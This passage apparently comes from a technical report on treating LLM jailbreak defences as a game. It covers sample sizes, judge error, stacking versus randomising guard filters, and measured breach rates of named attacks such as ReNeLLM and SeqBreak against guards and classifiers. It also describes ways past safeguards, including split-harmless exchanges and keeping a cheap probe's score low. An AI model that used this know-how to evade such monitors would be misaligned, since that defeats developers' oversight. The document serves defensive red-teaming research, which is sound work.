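Every measured cell has some error. If each cell is within δ (delta) of its true value, and the developer finds a mixture p* that is ε-minimax for the measured table, then p* is (ε + 2δ)-minimax for the true table.

To prove this, let V(p) be the worst-case expected loss of mixture p in the true table, and let V̂(p) be the same quantity in the measured table. The expected loss against any attack is a weighted average of the cells in one column, so an error of at most δ in each cell changes it by at most δ. V(p) and V̂(p) are the largest of these expected losses in their respective tables, so they also differ by at most δ for every mixture.

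Now let v and v̂ be the true and measured values of the game, and let p₀ be a minimax mixture for the true table. The measured value can't exceed the measured worst case of p₀, so

v̂ ≤ V̂(p₀) ≤ V(p₀) + δ = v + δ.

For the developer's mixture,

V(p*) ≤ V̂(p*) + δ ≤ v̂ + ε + δ ≤ v + ε + 2δ.

Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019) prove the corresponding result for equilibria of games with any number of players in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) states it in the same form, as twice the cell error plus the solver's error.

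The factor of two is necessary. Suppose there is one attack and two policies with true losses of 0.48 and 0.52, both measured as 0.50, so δ is 0.02. The developer may pick the worse policy, whose loss is 0.04, or 2δ, above the best. But a developer who only wants a limit on the loss, and doesn't mind whether another mixture would have been better, needs to add δ only once, since the true worst-case loss is at most V̂(p*) + δ.

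Running hedge for longer therefore soon stops being worthwhile. With δ = 0.02, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about 100 times as many rounds by the general formula, but lowers the total margin only from 0.05 to 0.041.

### How many trials each cell needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of trials without any assumption about the breach rate. If a cell is the average of n independent results between 0 and 1, the chance that it is off by δ or more is at most 2 exp(−2nδ²). For K cells, the chance that at least one of them is off by that much is at most K times larger. Keeping this below 5% requires

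n ≥ ln(2K/0.05) / (2δ²).

With 8 safeguards and 19 attacks, the table has 152 cells. For δ = 0.02, the formula gives 10,891 trials per cell, or about 1.66 million in total. If a trial means a full run of 80 tries, each cell could take about 870,000 queries. Halving δ quadruples the number of trials. At δ = 0.02, doubling the number of attacks adds only about 870 trials per cell, but it also doubles the number of cells.

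Published tests are much smaller. With 100 trials per cell, the same formula gives δ = 0.21 across the 152 cells, so if the measured rate is 30%, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 51%.

The calculation allows the errors in different cells to be related, so the team can use the same harmful goals against every safeguard. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) uses a sharper correction that assumes the cells are independent, but here it would save only about 30 trials per cell. Trials within a cell do have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong. For example, running 100 goals 109 times each gives a precise breach rate for those 100 goals but much less information about the next goal an attacker brings.

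Some methods need fewer trials. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) describes bounds based on Bennett's inequality, which takes account of how much the results vary. If the developer knew that a cell's breach rate was at most 2%, they would need about 1,110 trials instead of 10,891. In practice the developer also has to estimate the variation, so the reduction is smaller. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues test in batches and stop testing options that are clearly worse than another option whatever the opponent does. A red team could drop a weak safeguard this way after a few hundred trials and use the remaining trials on the others.

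Some tables also take fewer trials to estimate than others. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, prove that in the worst case any method needs on the order of 1/ε² trials. Estimating the value of a two-by-two table whose solution is a true mixture can take far fewer. In the running example with ε = 0.02, their formula gives about 56 trials, compared with 2,500 at the worst-case rate, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, a developer needs the strategy as well as the value, and they also show that finding a near-optimal strategy can take more trials than finding a near-correct value.

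A developer could also test the final mixture directly. For each attack, the team runs new trials in which the system draws a safeguard from p* every time. This leaves 19 rates to estimate instead of 152, and only underestimates matter, so Hoeffding's inequality requires 7,426 trials per attack for δ = 0.02, or about 141,000 in total. This checks the worst-case loss of p* with less than a tenth of the trials needed for the full table, but provides no evidence on whether another mixture would do better.

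Many cells will show no breaches at all. If the true breach rate is b, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on b of roughly 3/n:

| Trials with no breach | 95% upper limit on the breach rate |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

These limits are for one cell chosen in advance. If the limits must hold across all 152 cells at once, zero breaches in 100 trials shows only that each rate is below about 7.7%. A developer who wants to rule out a breach rate of one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a breach, even for a single cell (one attack on one safeguard).

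### When the judge is wrong

More trials reduce sampling error, but they don't help if the team miscounts the breaches. In most large tests a judge, usually another language model, decides whether an output is harmful. Suppose it recognises a share TPR of real breaches and wrongly flags a share FPR of harmless outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will then average

TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b),

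where b is the true breach rate. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. A loss table with errors like that would shift the mixture towards the wrong safeguard, and δ has to include them.

If the team knows TPR and FPR for a cell, it can solve the formula for b. With TPR = 0.9 and FPR = 0.1, the correction multiplies the sampling error by 1.25, so the number of trials needed rises from 10,891 to about 17,000. But the error rates may differ from cell to cell. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely did so with other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes judges as less reliable when the attack or the model changes,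 and both change across a loss table.

Repeated tries make false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, 80 tries per goal will produce at least one false flag for about 55% of the goals the attack never achieved.

Some of the requests used in red-team tests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of 160 supposedly harmful requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political activities category. Counting answers to such requests as breaches would push the developer towards stricter safeguards for no benefit.

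### Nineteen attacks and fifteen defences

Luo and Han's study shows how much of a loss table a careful test can provide. They first ran 19 attacks against six models with no added safeguards, using 100 harmful goals. They divided the attacks into five groups and gave every attack in a group the same query budget per goal: 5 queries in two groups, and 15, 36 and 80 in the other three. From these results they chose five attacks to represent the rest: Adaptive, DSN, Refusal, SeqBreak and ReNeLLM.

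The 15 defences work at three stages. Input modification rewrites the request or adds safety instructions, while input and output filters, which Luo and Han call guards, check the request and the response. Luo and Han discarded combinations that made ordinary answers noticeably worse, then ran the five attacks against the rest on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Their headline figure is the average percentage reduction in attack success across the five attacks and two models. The table shows this average beside the highest success rate that any attack still achieved on either model.

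| Set-up | Average reduction | Highest remaining success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two input guards (Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard) | 86.7% | 57% (ReNeLLM) |
| Four input guards | 95.4% | 21% (ReNeLLM) |
| Best input modification | 30.5% | 100% (Adaptive, SeqBreak) |
| Three output guards (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, GuardReasoner) | 86.7% | 53% (SeqBreak) |
| Four output guards | 87.6% | 53% (SeqBreak) |
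| Recommended three-stage combination for security | 97.4% | 7% (ReNeLLM) |

Input modification did little by itself. The guards did much better, and combining stages gave the best results. The recommended combination reduced the quality of ordinary answers by 9.2% on Luo and Han's measure and added about two seconds to each response.

Despite an average reduction of 86.7%, the two input guards let ReNeLLM succeed on more than half the goals, and attackers who look for whatever works will use it. The average also depends on which attacks are in the test. Adding a sixth attack that the guards always stop would raise it to 88.9% without making the system any safer.

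A follow-up test on newer models with 200 goals shows a further problem with measuring reductions in percent. One combination of input and output guards achieved an average reduction of 92.3% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.1% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Yet with the guards in place, no attack succeeded on more than 1% of goals on GPT-5.4-mini, while SeqBreak still succeeded on 13% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Some attacks had hardly worked on GPT-5.4-mini even without the guards, so a single remaining breach counted as a poor reduction. A loss table should therefore hold the attack success rates that remain with the guards in place.

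Read that way, the two set-ups that tie at 86.7% are a good case for mixing. On Vicuna, SeqBreak succeeds on 9% of goals against the two input guards and 53% against the three output guards, while ReNeLLM succeeds on 43% and 4%. Using the input guards with probability 0.59 brings both attacks' success rates to 27%, well below the worst case of either set-up alone. The randomly chosen set-up would have to stay in place for the attacker's whole budget of tries, because Luo and Han counted successes over that budget. With 100 goals per cell, the error bound from Hoeffding's inequality across these ten cells is 17 percentage points, slightly more than the 16-point gain over the better set-up. So the measurements suggest that mixing would help but don't establish it. Running both set-ups on every request would add another row to the table, and its performance would depend on how often they fail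 together.

Judge errors add to the uncertainty. Luo and Han labelled 500 outputs by hand and found that their judge agreed with them on 82% of outputs from undefended models and 90% from defended ones. The many cells with no recorded breaches suggest that the judge rarely counts a blocked request as a breach. It could still have missed real breaches. If it recognises only 80% of them, the upper limit on the true rate after 100 goals with no recorded breaches is 3.7% instead of 3%.

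Apart from attacks that nobody has listed, the biggest gap is that 14 of the 19 attacks were never tested against a defence. Luo and Han acknowledge that choosing attacks by their success on undefended models may miss some that work well against a particular safeguard, and their results suggest that this is likely. ReNeLLM was the least successful of the five chosen attacks on undefended Vicuna, at 91%, but by far the most successful against the two input guards. Any of the attacks they left out could similarly rank higher against a safeguard. They also excluded attacks that take several turns of conversation, the kind that did best in Wang and colleagues' tests. Luo and Han considered testing every attack against every defence but decided it would take too much computing, since the project took about 2,200 hours of GPU time even with five attacks.

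## Choosing one safeguard at random or running several together

A mixture sends each request through one safeguard policy and leaves the others idle. A developer whose policies are filters could also run several of them on the same request. There are three main ways to combine filters:

- Draw one at random and follow its decision.
- Run them all and block the request if any of them flags it (a stack).
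- Run them all and block the request if those that flag it carry enough weight between them (a weighted vote).

If only breaches matter, running several safeguards together does at least as well as choosing one at random. But it also refuses harmless requests more often and takes more computing.

### Why a stack stops more attacks

Suppose each filter passes or blocks the text without changing it. As before, b(i, j) is the chance that attack j breaches policy i. Let b(all, j) be the chance that attack j breaches the stack.

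A prompt that breaches the stack has passed every filter, so it would also have breached any one of them working alone. This means that b(all, j) ≤ b(i, j) for every filter i. A mixture's breach rate, being a weighted average, can't be lower than the smallest b(i, j). So for every attack j and every mixture p,

b(all, j) ≤ min over i of b(i, j) ≤ b(p, j).

This holds for every attack, including the worst one, so the stack's worst-case breach rate is at most the value of the game played with single filters.

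The proof holds even if the filters fail together. It assumes that the attacker sends the same text to a single filter as to a stack, which may not be true in a long conversation, because a stack might block an early message that a single filter would have let through. The proof doesn't cover safeguards that rewrite the request or add instructions, because these change what the model sees and writes.

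In the running example, attack 1 gets past policy A 10% of the time and past B 50% of the time, while attack 2 gets past them 70% and 20% of the time. If A and B are filters that fail independently, running both lets attack 1 through with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and attack 2 with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The worst case is 0.14, compared with 0.367 for the best mixture.

Filters rarely fail independently, but the stack does better here than choosing one filter at random, even if the filters' failures overlap as much as possible. Attack 2 gets past B only 20% of the time, so it gets past both filters at most 20% of the time. The limit for attack 1 is 10%, so the worst case is 20%. With that much overlap, a developer who knew which attack was coming and picked the better filter for it would do as well as the stack.

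The same reasoning applies to the two set-ups that Luo and Han measured on Vicuna, where the best mixture let each attack succeed on 27% of goals. Against the same prompts, running both set-ups on every request would limit SeqBreak to 9% and ReNeLLM to 4%.

### What a stack costs

For false refusals, the inequality is reversed. A stack refuses a harmless request if any filter flags it, so its false refusal rate is at least that of its worst filter, which no mixture can exceed. In the example, A refuses 2% of harmless requests and B refuses 5%. The mixture refuses 4%, while the stack refuses between 5% and 7%, or 6.9% if the errors are independent.

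With c = 0.5, as before, the stack's total loss is 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.069, or about 0.175, which is less than half the mixture's 0.387. The mixture would have the lower total only if c were above about 7.8.

Longer stacks are harder to justify. Eight filters that each refuse 1% of harmless requests could together refuse as many as 8%. To get back to 1%, the developer would have to loosen every threshold, so each filter would miss more attacks. The proof compares a stack with a mixture of the same filters at the same thresholds, so it doesn't settle which is better at an equal false refusal rate.

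Developers of deployed systems face this trade-off even with a single classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Fable 5 had also launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology-related blocks by about 85%.

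In both cases, a blocked request goes to a less capable model, so a harmless user gets a weaker answer instead of none. Each false refusal then does less harm, which lowers c and makes stricter safeguards easier to justify.

A stack also takes more computation than a mixture, which runs only one filter per request. On harmless traffic, a stack usually runs every filter, because none of them blocks the request and ends the checks early. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the company's classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, so two systems of that size would add nearly half. The added delay can be smaller, because filters that read the same text can run at the same time, and the user then waits only for the slowest.

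### When a random draw still makes sense

Some safeguards can't run together. For instance, a request can go to only one of two differently trained models, and two rewriting steps may undo each other's changes. Many randomised defences for image classifiers also alter the image or the network. For safeguards like these, the proof is no reason to prefer a stack, and a mixture may be the only way to use them all.

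The other reason is that the budget may be too small to run every filter on every request. Suppose A and B each use one unit of the budget per request, and the developer can use 1.5 units on average. The best plan is to run both filters on half of all requests, B alone on 38%, and A alone on 12%. If the filters fail independently, the worst-case breach rate is 0.228, compared with 0.367 when one filter is chosen at random for each request and 0.14 when both run on every request.

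This plan is itself a mixture, over a table with a row for each feasible combination of filters. Eight filters have 255 possible combinations. If the filters only read text and don't change it, a red team can run all eight on the same prompts, record each decision, and work out from the records how any combination would have done. For ε = 0.05, the general formula for hedge requires 4,434 rounds for 255 rows, less than three times as many as for eight. The records don't show what would happen if attackers tuned their prompts to a particular combination, so the team still has to attack the chosen combination directly.

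### When a weighted vote makes no mistakes

A stack blocks too much if its filters often flag harmless requests. A weighted vote can avoid this, and Freund and Schapire show when it works. Their result comes from boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many classifiers, each only slightly better than guessing, into one accurate classifier.

The analysis uses a table with a row for each classifier and a column for each example. A cell is 1 if the classifier gets the example wrong and 0 otherwise. For safeguards, each row is a filter and each column is a prompt, with both harmful and harmless prompts included. A filter is wrong if it passes a harmful prompt or blocks a harmless one.

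Suppose some mixture of the filters errs with probability below one half on every prompt in the list. Then the filters that get any given prompt wrong have less than half of the total weight, so a weighted majority vote using the same weights is right on every prompt.

Here are three filters that each get a different prompt wrong.

| Method | Harmful prompt 1 | Harmful prompt 2 | Harmless prompt |
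| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter D | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Filter E | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Draw one at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Block if any filter flags it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Block if two filters flag it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random draw is wrong a third of the time on each prompt. The stack catches both harmful prompts but also blocks the harmless one because of E's mistake. The vote gets all three prompts right.

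By the minimax theorem, for any such table, either some mixture of filters errs less than half the time on every prompt, or the prompts can be weighted so that every filter is wrong on at least half the total weight. In the second case, no weighted majority of the filters gets every prompt right.

A stack, which blocks a request if any filter flags it, may do better than a majority vote. Suppose three filters each catch a different kind of attack and never block a harmless request. Only one filter catches each attack, so a majority vote lets them all through, while a stack stops them all. Voting is better suited to filters that look for the same thing and make different mistakes.

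The result also depends on each cell being a fixed 0 or 1 for one prompt, and it can fail when the cells are breach rates averaged over many prompts. In the running example, the best mixture has a breach rate of 0.367 against both attacks, which is below one half. But a vote that gives A a weight of one third and B two thirds always follows B, which attack 1 breaches half the time, so the vote does worse than the random draw.

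Boosting also builds the filters. Freund and Schapire swap the roles in the game, so that hedge puts its weights on the prompts. In each round, a training procedure supplies a filter that is wrong on at most 1/2 − γ (gamma) of the prompts by weight. Hedge then lowers the weights of the prompts this filter got right, so the prompts it got wrong count for more when the next filter is trained. After about 4 ln(N)/γ² rounds, a simple majority of the filters is right on all N prompts. With 1,000 prompts and γ = 0.1, that takes 2,764 filters, which is practical only if each one is tiny. With γ = 0.25, it takes 443.

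None of this guarantees anything about prompts outside the list. Freund and Schapire point out that standard learning theory can put a bound on the error on new examples, but it assumes that they come from the same source as the old ones. An attacker can look for prompts nothing like those on the list.

### A test of seven stacked safeguards

How much a stack gains over its best member depends on how often its members fail together. For two safeguards that see the same prompts and have breach rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed write the chance that both fail as

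p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their failures. With ρ = 0, this is the product used for independent filters. In the running example, a correlation of 0.2 raises the stack's breach rate against attack 2 from 0.14 to 0.177. The correlation there can't exceed about 0.33, because attack 2 would then get past both filters more often than it gets past B alone.

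Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that three different measurements can go by the name of shared failure:

- whether attackers can reach the same harmful goals past each safeguard when they tune a new prompt to each one
- whether the same prompt gets past both safeguards, which is what the formula describes
- how often attackers succeed when they tune their prompts to the whole stack.

They measured all three on a stack of seven safeguards protecting Vicuna-7B, then repeated the measurements on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses harmful requests much more readily. Both are small, old models. The safeguards were the improbable-text filter and the language-model classifier described earlier (the guard classifier), a simpler check for odd strings, two probes, a refusal prompt and a perturbation aggregator. A probe is a light classifier applied to the model's internal activity. The aggregator sends the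 model several slightly altered copies of the request and follows the majority of the responses.

The tests used two families of attack. One was a large automated search. In the other, a language model wrote the prompts and tried about a thirtieth as many. These are the results on Vicuna, with false refusals measured on 100 harmless prompts chosen to resemble the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | Search attack | Model-written attack | False refusals |
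| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Improbable-text filter | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Odd-string check | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Middle-layer probe | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Early-layer probe | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Refusal prompt | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Guard classifier | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

Among pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard classifier, the correlation between the goals that the search attack reached past each safeguard ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. These correlations aren't strong evidence of shared weaknesses, and a developer can't use them to decide which safeguards complement each other. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguard, the goals reached in any two runs had an average correlation of 0.620. Only five pairs of safeguards exceeded this baseline, by at most 0.026,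 and the three estimates behind the baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. Most of the correlation arose because some harmful goals are easier to achieve than others, and adjusting for this removed 71% of it.

To find out whether the same prompts get past different safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven on one set of 800 attack prompts. The improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so their failures were perfectly correlated with each other and with those of the unprotected model. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unprotected model in any such test. The guard classifier blocked 786 of the 800.

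With the guard classifier, attacks on the full stack succeeded on 2.3% of goals, too close to the 3% for the classifier alone to tell them apart. Without it, attacks on the other six safeguards run together succeeded on 57% of goals, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. Testing the six separately and counting the goals on which all of them failed predicts a lower rate, 47%. This method was also too optimistic for all four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, and no pair did better than its stronger member.

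Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards. For the two pairs made up only of filters and probes, a simpler explanation is that the separate tests missed some breaches. They must have, because the proof above shows that any goal attackers can reach past both safeguards is also within reach past each one alone. Chance alone can produce a gap of this size. By the formula, two runs that each succeed on 74% of goals, with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on only 67%, even with no safeguard present. The shortcut's predictions for these pairs were 65% and 67%, while direct attacks succeeded on 72% and 75% of goals. The predicted improvement therefore seems to have come mostly from luck in the searches.

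Interactions between the members better explain the false refusals. If the full stack refused only the harmless prompts that at least one member refused alone, its false refusal rate would be 0.60. The measured rate was 0.83, slightly above the 0.81 expected if the members refused independently. Of the 100 harmless prompts, the stack refused 23 that no member had refused alone. The 0.60 prediction would have been almost exact if the members were all filters that only read text, but the refusal prompt and the aggregator both change what the model writes. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398. With these figures, the full stack has a lower total loss than the guard classifier alone only if c is below about 0.012.

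On Llama 2, the full stack had no breaches in 300 attempts but refused every harmless prompt in both sets. Without any safeguards, the model already refused half of the first set. One safeguard in the stack may have helped the attacker. On prompts tuned against the aggregator, attacks succeeded 53% of the time with that safeguard and 42% without it, though this difference could be due to chance. A developer who adds a safeguard that alters the request therefore has to test the whole system again.

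The guard classifier's results depended heavily on the attack. With it in place, the search attack succeeded at a rate of 0.03, but the model-written attack succeeded at a rate of 0.19, barely below the 0.22 with no safeguard. The search attack's larger budget can't explain this gap, because the model-written attack did better with fewer tries.

This result also means the guard classifier no longer dominates the other safeguards, because the refusal prompt does better against the model-written attack. Using the classifier 81% of the time and the refusal prompt 19% of the time would reduce the worst case from 0.19 to about 0.17. The case for mixing is weak, because that gain is smaller than the measurement error and the refusal prompt blocked 39% of the harmless prompts.

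Running the guard classifier and the refusal prompt together looks more promising than choosing one at random. The classifier only reads text, so adding it to a model that already has the refusal prompt can't make any given prompt more likely to succeed. With both in place, the model-written attack would therefore succeed at most 7% of the time on the prompts in this test. Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't test this pair.

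### Reserving the costly check for suspicious exchanges

Instead of choosing a filter at random, a developer who can't run every filter on every request can screen all requests with a filter that uses little compute and send only the suspicious ones to a filter that uses more. Cunningham and colleagues built Constitutional Classifiers++ this way to stop Anthropic's models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

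The previous generation of safeguards ran two classifiers together, one reading the request and the other reading the answer. Attackers got past both with prompts and answers that looked harmless separately but were obviously harmful when read together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer in light of the request. It takes 50% more computing, but red-teamers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often per query.

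To reduce computation, the developers put a smaller classifier in front, then replaced it with a linear probe, which reuses calculations the model has already made and adds almost no computation. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. The probe would always win a yes-or-no vote with these weights, but the system adds graded scores, so a confident score from the classifier can outweigh an uncertain one from the probe.

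Combining the probe and the classifier improved results even at an equal refusal rate, which the proof for stacks does not settle. Cunningham and colleagues set the probe, the classifier and the combination each to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The combination missed fewer attacks than either alone. It also beat a pair of ordinary classifiers, whose scores were more closely correlated with each other than the probe's were with the classifier's. They chose the weights on the same test data, which slightly inflates the result, though equal weights did nearly as well.

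This table compares the four red-teamed systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Refusals on live traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
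| Two-stage system without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system uses about one fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. During a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. The system's refusal rate was 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the first published version, although two intermediate designs had lower rates.

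Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None found a universal jailbreak, which here means an attack that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

These figures are encouraging, but the comparison between systems rests on very few discovered vulnerabilities. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would yield one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the exchange classifier's rate, they would yield one or none almost half the time. The target questions and rewards also changed between campaigns. The tests are therefore much stronger evidence for the savings in computing than for any gain in robustness over the exchange classifier.

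The discovery rate also shouldn't go into a loss table as a breach rate. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries measures how hard it was to find a working attack. Once found, that attack got answers to at least six of the eight questions, so until the developer fixes the weakness, the attack's column would hold a loss of at least 0.75 on those questions.

For the same money, the developer could have run the classifier on a random 5.5% of exchanges, but it would then have checked only 5.5% of the attacks. Running it on the exchanges that the probe flags covers more of the attacks, as long as the probe flags attacks more often than ordinary traffic. But an attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the classifier. If the filters are stacked instead, an attack must get past every one of them.

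The developer could also send the classifier a random 1% of the exchanges that the probe hadn't flagged. No attacker could then be sure of avoiding the classifier, and its workload would grow by less than a fifth.

Self-assessment can also catch some of what the probe misses. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes having Claude assess the safety of each conversation just after it responds. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Because the assessment comes after the response, it can't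 prevent the breach it detects.

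## Tests of randomised defences

Researchers developed the idea of drawing a defence at random while trying to protect image classifiers. An attacker alters a photo so slightly that a person wouldn't notice, yet the classifier gives it the wrong label. The defender has several classifiers and draws one at random for each image. Each classifier is a row of the loss table, each way of altering images is a column, and the loss is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong. Most papers instead report robust accuracy, the share that the classifier gets right under attack.

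Random draws have improved robust accuracy, but by much less than researchers first reported. In one set of tests, an apparent gain of 15 points became a loss of 5 under an attack designed for random draws. The gains that have remained under that attack are roughly 3 to 5 points.

### Why no single classifier settles the game

The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) asked whether any single classifier, however trained, could be the best answer to every attack. In their zero-sum game, the defender picks a classifier and the attacker picks a small change to each image. The attacker also incurs a penalty, either for each image changed or for the size of the changes. Without the penalty, the game can have a trivial equilibrium in which the attacker pushes every image towards the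 decision boundary, where the classifier switches labels, and the defender can do nothing about it.

With the penalty, the game has no equilibrium in which each side sticks to one choice. The best attack changes only images near the boundary, since changing the others incurs the penalty and achieves nothing. The best classifier against that attack gives the strip beside the boundary a different label, which moves the boundary, so the attack is no longer the best one. Adversarial training has the same problem, because a different attack always works better against a classifier trained against one attack.

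The best replies in the example with policies A and B form a cycle in the same way. Attack 1 is the best reply to B, A is the best reply to attack 1, attack 2 is the best reply to A, and B is the best reply to attack 2.

Pinot and colleagues then show that a mixture can beat any single classifier. They find the best attack on the original classifier and add a second classifier that is the best reply to that attack. The second classifier makes some mistakes that the first doesn't, which gives the attacker new targets. But an attack aimed at one classifier tends to fail on the other, so many attacks work only some of the time.

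The paper illustrates this with a few points on a page. An attacker can force 8 errors from the original classifier, or 7 after adversarial training. If the defender picks at random between the original and the second classifier, with equal probability, 2 of the old attacks always work, while the other 6 and 3 new ones work half the time, for an average of 6.5 errors.

The proof applies only if the defender draws the original classifier with a probability above both λ and 1 − λ, where λ is the weight of the attacker's penalty. If λ is small, say 0.05, the proof covers only mixtures that use the original more than 95% of the time. It also doesn't quantify the improvement.

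Pinot and colleagues tested random switching between two neural networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes. They used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on attacks against the first, 20% of the time, having chosen these probabilities by trying several values. Accuracy under attack was 55%, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 40%, compared with 26%. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photos fell from 83% to 80%.

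### When the attacker also randomises

The attacker in that game couldn't randomise. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let both sides randomise in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. The original minimax theorem covers finite tables, but here the defender may have infinitely many classifiers and the attacker infinitely many changes. Meunier and colleagues prove that the two sides' guarantees still meet at one value if the loss is bounded and meets a technical continuity condition. The defender may not be able to reach that value exactly, but some mixture gets arbitrarily close. If the list of classifiers is finite, an exact equilibrium exists.

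The example uses only three points on a line. Half of the items are negative and lie at 0. The other half are positive, split evenly between −1 and +1. The attacker can move any item by up to 1. One classifier labels everything to the left of −1/2 positive, and the other labels everything to the right of +1/2 positive. Alone, each classifier mislabels a quarter of the items without an attack and all of them under attack.

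Choosing between the two classifiers with equal probability cuts the loss under attack from 1 to 3/4. The attacker can still move every positive item to 0, where both classifiers get it wrong. But only the first classifier misclassifies a negative item moved left, and only the second misclassifies one moved right. If the attacker always moved negative items right, the defender could switch to the first classifier and cut the loss to 1/2, so the attacker has to choose left or right at random too.

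Meunier and colleagues give two algorithms for finding the best mixture of a fixed list of classifiers. The first is a close relative of hedge. It starts from equal probabilities and, in each round, searches for the worst attack on the current mixture. It then subtracts a multiple of each classifier's loss to the attack found from that classifier's probability, and adjusts the results so that they again form a probability distribution. With a perfect search and eight classifiers, it needs 12,800 rounds to guarantee an error of at most 0.05, compared with 1,664 for hedge. But its guarantee also covers an imperfect search. If every classifier's loss to the attack found is within δ of its loss to the true worst attack, the error grows by at most 2δ.

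The second algorithm replaces the search with sampling. It tries many random changes to each item and takes a smoothed average of the losses, giving the most damaging changes the most weight. The smoothed problem is easier to solve. With less smoothing, its answer gets closer to the true worst case, but the bound on the sampling error grows exponentially.

On CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues alternated between training the networks against the current mixture and updating the probabilities. The mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by more than one percentage point. Training four networks took about twelve times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and the researchers say the experiments took too much computation to support precise conclusions.

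Attackers can also use hedge. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, ran the same weight updates over a set of classifiers, found an attack on the weighted set in each round, and chose at random among those attacks. Their test used 100 photos and five ready-made classifiers for ImageNet, a large photo collection. The last column below gives the accuracy of a defender who could pick the best of the five for each photo.

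| Attack | Average accuracy of the five | Accuracy of the best for each photo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best attack aimed at one classifier | 70.2% | 99% |
| Attack aimed at their averaged predictions | 26.2% | 55% |
| One round of the search | 16.2% | 36% |
| Full run with weight updates | 15.1% | 24.2% |

Randomising among the five defences, with any probabilities, gives at most 24.2% accuracy against the last attack. After the first round, the weight updates hardly changed the average accuracy. They helped the attacker mostly by removing safe choices for the defender.

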